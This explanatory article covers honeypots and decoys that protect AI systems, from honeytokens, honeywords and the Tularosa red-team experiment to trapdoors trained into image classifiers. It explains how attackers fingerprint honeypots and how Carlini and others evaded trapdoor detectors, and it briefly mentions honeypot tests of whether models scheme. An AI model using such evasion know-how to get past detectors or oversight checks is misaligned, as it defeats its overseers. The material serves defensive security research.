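# Honeypots for AI systems: fake training data, decoy models and decoy infrastructure

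## What a honeypot is and what attackers want from an AI system

In computer security, a honeypot is a fake system with no production use, which a defender places where intruders are likely to find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to it, so any contact is suspicious. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, dates the practice to the 1980s at the latest. Since 2019, researchers and companies have also built decoys against people who attack AI systems. These include false records in training data, weaknesses that a model's owner deliberately trains into it, fake model files and access keys, and imitations of servers that run models.

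### Terms

A honeypot can be a piece of data instead of a computer. An article published by Symantec (2003) uses a definition from the honeypot mailing list, which describes a honeypot as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". Fake data that fits this definition is called a honeytoken. In one of the article's examples, a hospital adds a record for a patient named John F. Kennedy to its database. No such patient exists, so no doctor or nurse needs the record, and an employee who opens it is probably looking at files out of curiosity. A fake password, spreadsheet or credit card number works the same way. A honeytoken can also lead an intruder to a honeypot. In another example, a company plants an email to its finance director containing a login for a financial server that is really a honeypot, so anyone who uses the login there has been reading the director's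 mail.

A canary is a unique marker, such as a random string, that should appear only where its owner put it. If it turns up elsewhere, the data around it was probably copied there too. "Decoy" is the general word for all of these.

Usage varies outside these definitions. Bridges and colleagues note that "canary" is also a common name for a honeypot that gives early warning of a break-in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses "tripwires" for anything that reveals an intruder and reserves "honeypot" for systems that let the defender watch an attacker's methods, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that the agency later ran a trial with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers and found that inconsistent terms make it hard for organisations to understand what vendors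 are offering.

"AI honeypot" has two other meanings, both separate from decoys that protect AI systems against attackers. One is a conventional honeypot that uses a language model to write its replies, such as Galah, which answers web requests and is part of Deutsche Telekom's decoy platform T-Pot. The other is a test of whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) uses coding tasks to test Google's Gemini models in this way.

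### Interaction levels

A honeypot's interaction level is how much of the real system's behaviour it reproduces. A low-interaction honeypot sends fixed replies for a few services and gives the visitor no operating system to explore. A high-interaction honeypot is usually a real machine with real software on it. Bridges and colleagues put medium-interaction honeypots between the two, with some real functions that the operator restricts to limit the danger. *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (2016) notes that it became common to drop the middle level, as the honeypot researcher Lance Spitzner had recommended, and to call everything that only emulates a service low-interaction.

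A more realistic honeypot takes more work and carries more risk. Deutsche Telekom compares a low-interaction honeypot to a film set, where the street looks real until someone steps through a door and finds scaffolding. Its fixed replies are enough to record automated attacks, which tend to send the same few requests everywhere, but a skilled attacker soon notices that the replies don't fit the requests. A full system keeps a skilled attacker occupied for longer, but an attacker who takes it over may be able to reach the real network from it.

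For AI servers the choice is harder, because attackers test how the model behaves. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, describe a framework that imitates AI servers using only fixed replies. They concede that anyone who submits a question with a checkable answer will find that nothing behind the decoy can reason. A real model would fix this, but the operator would have to pay for the computing, response times would vary in ways an attacker can measure, and the attacker would get a live model to use and manipulate, which is often their goal.

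### Why contact with an unused asset is strong evidence

Intruders are hard to detect on a busy system mainly because intrusions are rare compared with ordinary activity. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of an imaginary site with a few tens of workstations that produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each leaves about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

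Suppose a detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in every 1,000. That sounds accurate, but it produces about 100 false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are real is then

real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms) = 2 / (2 + 100) ≈ 2%.

At that rate, Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to the alarms. For two alarms in three to be real, the detector could flag only one harmless event in 100,000. Improving its ability to spot intrusions would hardly help, since it already catches all of them. The number of harmless events determines the result. Axelsson called his assumptions reasonable but subjective, though the conclusion holds even if they change a lot.

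A decoy excludes most of the harmless events. Suppose the same site adds a fake database. Each day one of the two intruders touches it, and once every ten days an employee opens it by mistake. Over ten days the decoy raises ten real alarms and one false one, so 10 / 11, or about 91%, are real. It also misses half of the intruders, because a decoy records nothing about attackers who don't touch it.

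Most organisations presumably see far fewer than two intrusions a day, so a smaller share of their alarms is real. If an intruder touches the decoy once a year and employees stumble on it three times, only one alarm in four is real, but four alarms a year are few enough to investigate properly. According to the Symantec article, contact with a honeytoken may come from a thief or a confused employee, and the defender needs other tools to find out which.

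Some interactions with a honeypot are stronger evidence of intent than others. *Building Honey-AI, Part 1*, the security-testing company Cobalt's account of its own AI honeypot, distinguishes viewing a fake access key from trying to use it. A person or a scanning program can come across the file containing the key by accident, but it is much harder to copy the key and submit it to a service by accident.

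The reasoning is also weaker for decoys on the open internet. Automated scanners, including some run by research projects and companies that catalogue the internet, contact every address they can reach. In Hammouchi and Lenzini's eight-week test, 71% of the addresses that contacted their decoy sent a single request, and many belonged to known scanning services. Such a request to a public address is usually routine scanning, though it would be alarming if sent to a fake server deep inside a company's network.

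### What an AI system holds, and where

*Training data* is the text, images or records a model learned from. It can contain trade secrets or personal details, and it is often expensive to collect. Organisations commonly keep it in storage buckets, which are file containers on a cloud provider's machines. A bucket with the wrong permissions is open to anyone who knows its address.

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, usually together with configuration files. Checkpoints are kept in storage buckets, on the disks of the machines that run the model, and in experiment trackers such as MLflow. These trackers are databases where researchers log the settings, results and output files of each training run. An attacker can use the logs to work out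 which checkpoint is worth stealing.

*Computing time* is valuable because large models need costly processors. Notebooks and model servers give direct access to these processors. A notebook, such as Jupyter, is a web page where a researcher writes code and runs it on a server, so an intruder who gets in can run code there too. A model server, such as Ollama or vLLM, loads a model and answers requests over a network, so someone who reaches it without permission can run their own prompts at the owner's expense.

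*Paid keys* are strings that customers send with each request to a commercial model so that the provider knows whom to bill. According to Cobalt, they leak from public code repositories, configuration files, logs, developers' machines and chat exports. A gateway such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to several model providers, may hold keys for all of them. Using someone else's model or paid account without permission is called LLMjacking.

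*Stored prompts* remain in logs and chat histories and include whatever users have typed or uploaded, often confidential documents. Attackers also look for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Companies also put internal documents in vector databases such as Qdrant, which store passages of text as lists of numbers so that a program can find the passages closest in meaning to a question and give them to the model. Hammouchi and Lenzini built their fake Qdrant server to record attempts to list and copy its contents. It also records attempts to write to the database, since a false passage there can end up in the model's answers.

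*Tools* are programs a model can call to read a file, query a database or send an email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. An attacker who reaches an MCP server may have no interest in the model, because the tools give access to the company's other systems. Cobalt treats a request for the list of available tools as a sign of exploration, and a later call to a tool that runs commands or fetches secrets as a sign of intent.

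This list of targets doesn't measure how often attackers go after each one. Cobalt's list comes from a vendor explaining why its decoy is needed, and Hammouchi and Lenzini chose many of their fake services from published software flaws. In their test, 64% of the traffic was requests for a list of models or for a server's front page, which give little indication of what the senders would have taken.

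### Three routes to these assets

An attacker can break into the organisation's network, for instance with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and then move from machine to machine towards the buckets, notebooks and trackers. A dishonest employee is already inside the network. The Symantec article describes insiders as the main target for honeytokens, since they know the internal systems and have access to files that outsiders never see. Conventional decoys need little change to work in this setting, and a fake checkpoint in a bucket works much like a fake spreadsheet on a file server.

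An attacker can query the model through its public interface without breaking in, either as a paying customer or by using a stolen key to pass as one. With enough queries, they can attempt model extraction, which means training another model on the answers to copy the original's abilities. They can also search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that the model misclassifies because of changes too small for a person to notice. Contact with an ordinary honeypot is suspicious because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, but a public interface receives the attacker's queries along with everyone else's. A defender who wants a decoy therefore has to put it inside the model or its answers, and consider how it will affect honest customers.

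The remaining route is to use a server that its owner has left open. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that the documented setting for sharing it among several users opens it to every network the machine is on. They cite a study of 320,102 publicly reachable language model services that found a widespread lack of authentication. An attacker needs only a scanner to find such a server, and can then use it much as its owner would. The matching decoy is an imitation server on a public address. Hammouchi and Lenzini treat these separately from their imitations of commercial interfaces, which require a key. A fake open server attracts scanners within hours, while a planted key produces no evidence until somebody finds it and tries it.

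### Three purposes

People set up decoys to get early warning of attacks, to study attackers, or to prove a theft after it happens. A decoy that works for one of these purposes won't necessarily work for the others. For example, a fake model server on the internet may log thousands of requests without revealing whether anyone is inside the company's own network.

A decoy meant to give early warning belongs among the real assets, where an intruder will come across it but honest staff will not. It can be very simple, because it only has to raise an alarm. Its value depends on how soon after the break-in the alarm comes and whether someone responds. A decoy that nobody maintains can be worse than none. The NCSC trial found that badly configured tools may miss threats and create a false sense of security.

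Researchers who want to study attackers, by contrast, put decoys where many attackers will come and can tolerate a lot of noise, since they sort the records afterwards. They also benefit more from a higher interaction level, because an attacker who stays longer reveals more tools and aims. Bridges and colleagues add that occupying the attacker can be a goal in itself, because it leaves less time for real targets.

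Planted data can help prove a theft even if no alarm went off when it happened. The Symantec article mentions map publishers who added fake towns and roads to their maps, so that a competitor who copied the map also copied the fakes. Marked training data works the same way. The owner looks for the mark in a suspect's model, perhaps months later, and must then show that it could not have got there by chance or by some honest route. If every recipient of the data gets a different mark, the owner can also tell whose copy leaked. The method works only after the data has been stolen, and only if the owner has a suspect and some way to examine what the suspect built.

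## From 1986: decoys in ordinary networks and how well they work

Defenders have used decoys in ordinary computer networks for four decades, and researchers have tested them on professional attackers in a controlled experiment. These results are a point of comparison for any claim that a decoy protects an AI system.

### Stoll's bait

In August 1986, an accounting program at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California failed to balance its books because somebody had added an account with no billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Clifford Stoll, an astronomer, and his colleagues watched the intruder instead of shutting him out. They attached printers to the incoming lines and recorded his keystrokes. Over the next ten months they saw him attack about 450 computers, mostly at military and defence sites, and get into more than 30. He searched files for words such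 as "nuclear", "sdi" and "norad".

Technicians had traced the intruder's calls to a German city, but he never stayed connected long enough for them to find the individual telephone. The team therefore wrote fake memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defence programme, under the name SDInet. It added a mailing list and form letters offering more documents by post from a fictitious secretary. Only the files' owner and the system manager had permission to read them, and the team set alarms to show who opened them.

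The intruder found the files and read them for more than an hour, while the technicians completed the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the invented secretary, asking for classified information and a place on the mailing list. Stoll concluded that the information had passed from Germany to an American contact and that he was watching attempted espionage.

The billing error had already revealed the intruder. The bait kept him connected and provided evidence of his motive. The team had watched him for months and knew which words he searched for, an advantage most defenders lack. The file permissions prevented ordinary colleagues from opening the bait by accident, so an alarm meant that someone had a system manager's powers.

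### Simulated machines and fake data

Stoll's team put their bait on a real computer, but covering a whole network this way is expensive because each honeypot needs its own machine. *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (Provos, 2004) presented Honeyd, a program that simulates many computers at once on unused network addresses. Honeyd imitates how different operating systems handle network traffic, so that scanning tools mistake the simulated computers for real ones. It can also simulate the routes between them. Provos suggested using Honeyd to detect worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another, because a worm that tries addresses in bulk soon reaches unused ones.

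The word "honeytoken" dates from 21 February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros suggested on an intrusion-detection mailing list that defenders could plant fake accounts and documents as well as fake machines. Spitzner (2003), in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, replied with a design in which a defender puts a long made-up tracking number in a document titled "payroll" and sets the network's monitoring system to raise an alarm whenever that number crosses the network. This costs almost nothing, but a thief who encrypts the file before sending it will not trigger the alarm.

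The article Symantec published later that year extended its example of a fake login in the finance director's email. If each executive's mailbox contains a different fake login, the one an intruder tries shows whose mail they have read.

### Decoy documents and the properties of a good decoy

People had to make these early honeytokens by hand. In 2009, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, described a system that generates them in bulk as receipts, tax forms and other familiar documents. Each document can raise an alarm in several ways:

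- When someone opens it, a hidden beacon contacts the researchers' server. In a Word file, the beacon is a remote image that Word requests automatically.
- When someone sends it out unencrypted, a network monitor can recognise a hidden marker in the file.
- When someone tries a login from the document, the system that monitors the account raises an alarm. For fake Gmail accounts, a program checks the addresses of recent visitors and also reports if it can no longer log in, since a thief may have changed the password.

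Bowen and colleagues sent beacon documents to computer users and asked them to open the files. They reported that 21 of 26 attempts produced a signal. Four of the five failures involved software other than Microsoft Word or Adobe's PDF reader.

They also defined the properties that a decoy needs:

- *Believable:* a thief who sees one decoy and one real document can't tell which is real. For a perfect decoy, the probability of choosing correctly is 1/2, the same as for a coin toss.
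- *Enticing:* the thief is as likely to choose the decoy as the documents they came for.
- *Conspicuous:* the thief can find it in a few steps. A file on the desktop takes no steps at all.
- *Detectable:* using it raises an alarm, ideally every time.
- *Variable:* recognising some decoys doesn't help the thief recognise the next one. A hundred decoys that share a sentence fail this test.
- *Harmless to legitimate users:* the owner can always tell the decoys from real documents and gets to the real ones as easily as before.

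Some of these properties conflict. A decoy should fool a thief half the time but never fool its owner, which is possible only if the owner knows something the thief doesn't. This is realistic when the thief is a stranger with a stolen laptop, but a dishonest colleague may know as much as the owner. A tempting file in an obvious place will also attract honest employees, a problem Stoll avoided by restricting who could read his files. A beacon helps the owner detect when a document is opened, but it makes the document less believable to a thief who inspects the file first.

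Bowen and colleagues argue that believability may matter less than the other properties, because a thief often has to open a document to judge it, and opening it already raises the alarm. In their test they used file names such as "stolen passwords", which are tempting but not subtle.

For that test, the researchers set up machines with decoy files and posted the login details on web forums and chat channels, as if a novice had given them away by mistake. In the first week, 20 people logged in, and five of them set off an alarm by using or changing the fake credentials. The machines had no software that could open the documents, so the test didn't involve the beacons. The researchers also couldn't tell how many visitors were just curious and would never have used a stolen password. The test therefore shows that the alarms work but gives no reliable detection rate, and it included no actual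 insiders.

### Honeywords

Fakes must be believable when a thief has to choose between them and the real item before using any of them. The thief faces this choice in *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013), which proposes a way to detect the theft of a password file.

A website normally stores a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. A thief who steals these hashes guesses passwords, hashes each guess and looks for a match. According to slides from an RSA Conference talk on honeywords, a thief who then logs in as the user almost always succeeds and often goes unnoticed.

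In Juels and Rivest's scheme, the website stores k hashes for each user. One belongs to the real password and the other k − 1 belong to fakes, called honeywords. A separate computer, the honeychecker, knows only which position holds the real one. Suppose k is 20 and Alice's real password is in position 7. A login then works like this:

1. The website hashes whatever the visitor typed and compares it with Alice's 20 hashes.
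2. If nothing matches, the visitor typed a wrong password and the website refuses the login as usual.
3. If position 7 matches, the website sends the number 7 to the honeychecker, which confirms that it is correct.
4. If any other position matches, the honeychecker raises an alarm.

A thief who cracks all 20 hashes has 20 possible passwords for Alice. A random pick has a 5% chance of being the real one and a 95% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance of avoiding an alarm across m accounts is (1/20)^m, or 1 in 400 for two accounts.

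Alice has never seen the honeywords, so she is very unlikely to type one. An outsider guessing at the login page is also unlikely to hit one, unless the honeywords are common passwords or small variations on hers. A login with a honeyword is therefore strong evidence that somebody has stolen the password file and cracked at least part of it. This evidence is much more specific than contact with a honeypot, which may come from a routine scan. But the login doesn't show when the theft happened, or whether the person logging in is the thief or someone who bought the password.

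The 5% figure holds only if all 20 passwords look equally plausible. If the fakes are random strings and the real one is a dog's name followed by a year, the thief will choose correctly at once. If Alice uses the same password on another site and the thief has stolen that site's file too, the real password is probably the only one on both lists. A thief who also breaks into the honeychecker learns the position of each real password, and the scheme then protects Alice no better than ordinary hashing.

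### A controlled experiment with professional attackers

A honeypot's log records who interacted with it, but not what those attackers would have done without it. To find out, researchers need a comparison group. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, in *The Tularosa Study*, recruited more than 130 red teamers, professionals that organisations hire to attack their networks. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 of them.

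Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated company network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. For 60 participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. These answered scans almost exactly as real machines would but responded to nothing else, so every attack on them failed. The researchers told some participants with decoys and some without, "There may be deception on the network." They assigned people to the four resulting groups at random.

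| Group | People | Successful exploits reported (average) | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines (average) | People who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

An exploit is a technique that uses a software flaw to break into a machine. EternalBlue is a well-known exploit for Windows, and the researchers had left several machines open to it.

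The groups that faced decoys reported fewer successful exploits and directed commands at fewer real machines, about 23 on average compared with 32. Of these 60 participants, 6 took valuable files, compared with 13 of the 63 who faced no decoys. This last difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Among the participants who faced decoys, 52% of the commands that named a machine's address named a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so attackers who chose at random would have produced about the same figure. The result suggests that participants couldn't tell decoys from real machines, but not that they found the decoys especially attractive. Every one of these participants also set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. A single packet was enough to trigger the most sensitive alarm, so anyone who scanned the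 whole network would have set it off. Such an alarm is still useful to a defender whose staff have no reason to scan the network.

Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys. This person had received the warning, and also mistook several real machines for fakes.

### The effect of telling attackers

Attackers who were warned about the decoys first touched one after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't. They also aimed a common attack tool at more decoys, 3.4 compared with 1.7. One wrote afterwards, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." However, only 11 of the 30 warned attackers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who received no warning. The warned attackers apparently looked for decoys early on but pursued each one less far. A warning is therefore more useful to a defender who wants an early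 alarm than to a researcher who wants to watch an attacker at work.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that combining decoys with a warning has the greatest effect. Most of the drop in successful exploits seems to come from the decoys, since the warning lowered the average only from 2.3 to 1.9. It is safer to conclude that defenders lost little by revealing that decoys might exist. The researchers expect that revealing more, such as which product is in use and where, would make the decoys less effective.

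A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although the average number of reported exploits fell from 8.4 to 4.8. Some participants blamed traps that weren't there, and one complained of a day spent "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere". The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy. A real network has faults and odd settings that a suspicious attacker could mistake for traps, so a bluff might work better there, but the experiment provides no good evidence of this.

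The participants had one day, while more than half said that their usual jobs take a week or longer. They faced no punishment if caught, and no defenders responded to the alarms. More time would give attackers a better chance of recognising the decoys, although more realistic decoys might also be harder to recognise than these simple ones. The researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out the non-significant results for lack of space, so any single result near the significance threshold is weak evidence. The agreement across so many measures is more convincing. *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, also found that a different kind of deception, false output from commands on the attacked computer, stopped participants from completing a data theft.

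### The British trials

Experiments of this kind don't show whether ordinary organisations can run decoys well. Elizabeth Greenberg reported on the news site Digit that the NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency, had asked organisations for evidence on where deception is useful and how well it works on a national scale. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* describes the results of the trials that followed as positive so far.

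The trials also showed that success is hard to measure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC found that outcome-based measures take work to develop, and that without data and context a decoy produces noise rather than useful information. An organisation can easily count alarms, but it can't compare its results with those of an identical organisation that has no decoys.

Most organisations in the trials preferred to keep their decoys secret, despite evidence that public awareness can disrupt attackers, according to a blog summary of the findings, AppSec Adventures' *Cyber Deception in Practice* (2025). The red-team experiment supports only a limited form of openness, because it tested a vague warning to people already inside the network.

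### How attackers recognise honeypots

Attackers can also discover a honeypot without being warned. Thorsten Holz and Frédéric Raynal described ways to do this in 2005, including checks for virtual machines and debugging tools that suggest somebody is watching. Such checks help an intruder who is already on the machine, but attackers can recognise many low-interaction honeypots from the outside.

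*Bitter Harvest* (Vetterl and Clayton, 2018) showed that a single packet can be enough to identify a honeypot. Many honeypots use standard software libraries to handle the basic message exchange in protocols such as SSH, which people use to log in to remote machines. These libraries follow the protocol but differ in small ways from the software on the machines the honeypots imitate. An attacker can therefore send a carefully chosen message and compare the reply with those of real systems. The method had an equal error rate of 0.0183, which means that when it is set so that both kinds of error are equally common, it mistakes about 1.8% of real systems for honeypots and misses about 1.8% of honeypots. An attacker with thousands of possible targets loses very little by skipping 1.8% of the real ones.

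Vetterl and Clayton scanned the internet and found 7,605 honeypots of nine types. *Bitter Harvest* (2018), a summary on the computer security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that honeypots use libraries whose developers never intended them to behave exactly like the systems being imitated. Vetterl and Clayton point out that small patches therefore can't fix the differences. The operator has to replace the library or put the real software behind the decoy.

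Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis scanned the internet for badly configured household and industrial devices. They found 1.8 million, and identified 8,192 other devices as honeypots. Decoys were thus fewer than one in 200 of the apparent targets, and an attacker who made no effort to avoid them would rarely have met one.

The harm done when attackers recognize a honeypot depends on its purpose. If skilled attackers avoid a research honeypot, it will record mostly careless ones, and its operator may assume that all attackers are like them. A decoy inside a company can still give warning, because an intruder usually has to contact it to find out what it is.

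### When an attacker captures the honeypot

If attackers can really break into a honeypot, they may use it to attack other systems. CSO Magazine (2003) warned that attackers use most of the systems they capture this way, and that an owner who ignores a vulnerable machine may be liable for the damage. Stoll's team faced this problem because the intruder was using their real computers to reach other sites. They warned the managers of threatened sites and made sure they could disconnect him. When he seemed about to copy sensitive files, they could add noise to the line that looked like an ordinary network fault.

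Bowen and colleagues let anyone connect to their decoy machines but restricted outgoing connections. They first planned to attract people who scan for weak passwords, but those attackers seemed interested only in adding the machines to botnets, which are networks of captured computers. The researchers considered that too dangerous on a university network, even with the restrictions, and abandoned the plan. Restricting outgoing connections reduces the danger but can also reveal the honeypot, because an intruder who tries to reach another machine may notice that the connection is blocked.

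The decoys in the red-team experiment avoided the problem because no attack on them could succeed. A honeytoken is even safer, as long as the fake login gives no access to anything valuable.

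## From 2019: traps trained into a model to expose adversarial inputs

Decoy machines and files can't catch an attacker who only sends altered images through a model's public interface. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed putting the decoy inside the model. They trained a deliberate weakness, called a trapdoor, into image classifiers so that attacks would tend to exploit it and become recognisable. By 2021, other researchers had broken the defence.

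### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and gives every possible label a probability. Suppose an attacker has a photo of a stop sign and wants the model to label it as a speed limit sign. The loss for the speed limit label is a number that falls as the model gives that label a higher probability. The gradient measures, for each pixel, how fast the loss changes as the pixel gets brighter. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the gradient for all the pixels at once.

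A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient to change the image in many small steps:

x_new = clip(x_old − α · sign(∇ℓ(F(x_old), y_t)))

Here x is the image, F is the model, y_t is the label the attacker wants, ℓ is the loss for that label and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, and α is the step size. The clip function stops any pixel from moving too far from its original value.

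In most of the PGD attacks that Shan and colleagues ran, pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, each of 100 steps changed a pixel by 0.1, and no pixel could move by more than 8 in total. If brightening a pixel with the value 120 lowers the loss, the first step raises the pixel to 120.1, and later steps can raise it no higher than 128. A person would hardly notice these changes, but together they can change the label the model assigns.

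An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by sending the model slightly different images and comparing the outputs. They can also train a substitute model and create adversarial examples against it, because these often work on other models with similar training data.

### How to build a trapdoor

Researchers had already broken many defences that tried to remove a model's weaknesses or hide its gradients. Shan and colleagues instead added a weakness that is easier to find than the natural ones. A gradient search moves towards lower loss and tends to settle in the first deep dip it reaches. If the model's owner creates a large dip, many searches should end there, and the owner knows what the resulting inputs look like.

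The training method comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone slips altered examples into a model's training data so that a hidden pattern later produces an answer of their choice. Here the owner does this to their own model. To protect the speed limit label, the owner takes four steps:

1. *Choose a pattern, Δ.* In the simplest version, this is a square of 6 × 6 random pixel values in the bottom right corner. The owner blends it in faintly, at 10% strength. A pixel of 100 under a pattern value of 200 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110.
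2. *Train the model to respond to the pattern.* The owner adds it to some of the training images and labels those images "speed limit", whatever they show.
3. *Record a signature.* The owner runs many images with the pattern through the model and averages the activations, which are the numbers that the model's internal units produce. The activations come from just before the model converts its results into probabilities.
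4. *Compare each new input with the signature.* If the model labels an image "speed limit" and its activations are too similar to the signature, the detector flags the image as adversarial.

The training in step 2 looks for the weights θ that minimise

ℓ(y, F_θ(x)) + λ · ℓ(y_t, F_θ(x + Δ)).

The first term penalises the model for giving an ordinary image x any label other than its correct label y. The second penalises it for giving an image with the pattern any label other than the protected label y_t. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. The model can keep both terms low because ordinary images don't contain the pattern.

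If g(x) is the list of activations for image x, the signature S is the average of g(x + Δ) over many images. The detector flags x when

cos(g(x), S) = g(x) · S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖) > φ.

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The owner sets the threshold φ by measuring this similarity for ordinary images. If 5% of them exceed φ, the false-positive rate is 5%.

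Suppose a model has only three units at this point and the signature is (1, 4, 8), which has length 9. An altered stop sign produces the activations (2, 3, 6), which have length 7. Their similarity to the signature is (2 + 12 + 48) / (7 × 9) = 62 / 63, or about 0.98. A genuine speed limit sign produces (6, 3, 2), which also has length 7, but its similarity is 34 / 63, or about 0.54. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector flags the altered stop sign and accepts the genuine speed limit sign.

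Shan and colleagues also show mathematically that an input whose activations closely resemble the trapdoor's will very probably receive the protected label. They acknowledge that they don't prove an attacker's search will always lead to such an input. The defence therefore depends on how attackers search, which the researchers could only test by experiment.

### Detection rates and costs

They ran six kinds of attack on four image classifiers. The table shows the results when every label had its own trapdoor, with the detector set to a 5% false-positive rate.

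| Task | Labels | Lowest detection rate across the six attacks | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 94.1% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 95.6% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Small photos of objects (CIFAR10) | 10 | 94.0% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 94.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about one percentage point, even with 1,283 trapdoors in one model. Training took up to 50% longer. When Shan and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate to 2%, the detector still caught at least 88.3% of the adversarial images.

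The accuracy figures don't show the number of false alarms, which is high because the detector checks every customer's images. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images a day and 100 of them are adversarial. With a detection rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector flags 94 adversarial images and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Ordinary images can resemble the signature by chance, so a trapdoor is subject to Axelsson's base-rate problem, which an ordinary honeypot avoids.

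The trapdoors also withstood attempts to remove them. An attacker with full knowledge of a trapdoor can retrain a copy of the model to forget it, then search that copy for adversarial examples. The detector missed most of these examples, but at most 6.7% of them fooled the deployed model. Examples made using the original model, before the owner added the trapdoor, fooled the deployed model at most 3% of the time. The trapdoor had changed the model so much that attacks on the other versions rarely transferred to it. When attackers trained a substitute on the model's answers, the substitute acquired the trapdoor too. Later researchers used this effect to recognise copied models.

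### Carlini's break

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, offered to test the defence after a major security conference accepted the paper. He reports in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that the basic version was "completely ineffective".

He left the trapdoor in place and searched for adversarial examples that avoided it. In the three-unit example, this means finding an altered stop sign that the model labels "speed limit" but whose activations look more like (6, 3, 2) than (1, 4, 8).

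Carlini first combined both aims in a single score, which rose when the model made a mistake and fell when the activations resembled the signature. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain why it worked for him. He measured the result with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. His attack reduced the AUC to 0.46.

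A combined score can waste effort by making an image ever more wrong when it is already wrong enough. His improved attack therefore works on one aim at a time:

1. If the model still labels the image correctly, change the image to cause a mistake.
2. If the model already makes a mistake, change the image to make it less similar to the signature.
3. Repeat, without letting any pixel move beyond the usual limit.

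These steps can undo each other, so in step 1 Carlini removes the part of the change that would affect the similarity score. The improved attack reduced the AUC to 0.02. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the adversarial images. The work took two and a half hours from when he first opened the code, and he published a recording of it.

The attacker doesn't need to know the signature, because they can estimate it by creating many adversarial examples with an ordinary attack and averaging their activations. The defence relies on those activations resembling the signature, so their average is a good estimate.

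### The amended defence

Shan and colleagues added both attacks to the final version of their paper, along with two countermeasures. The first compares only a small random sample of the model's units with the signature, and the owner can change the sample at any time. The second uses several trapdoors for each label.

In a test on handwritten digits, the attack that uses the exact signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic version. Its success rate fell to about 40% when the detector used a random 5% of the units. Extra trapdoors helped only slightly. Against the attack that estimates the signature, the two measures together brought the success rate below 40%. The researchers called these results preliminary. Carlini didn't test the amended version, so he described his break as partial.

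In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues attacked a version of the defence that sampled units at random. Carlini was a co-author, and the method refines his alternating attack. At a false-positive rate of 5%, all of their attacks on the CIFAR10 classifier succeeded, compared with 2% in the defence's own evaluation. Even with the detector set to flag half of all ordinary images, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. The attacks took a few minutes on one graphics processor, and the defence's creators confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

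Bryniarski and colleagues assumed that the attacker has both the model and the detector, whereas Shan and colleagues assumed that the detector stays secret. A secret detector might therefore still offer some protection. The evidence for this is the preliminary test on handwritten digits, in which more than a third of the attacks succeeded at some settings. The paper reporting that test predicted that stronger attacks would follow.

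### HoneyModels

*HoneyModels* (Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) describes a related defence that looks for the trap in the image itself instead of in the model's activations. Abdou and colleagues had presented the defence at a military communications conference in 2021.

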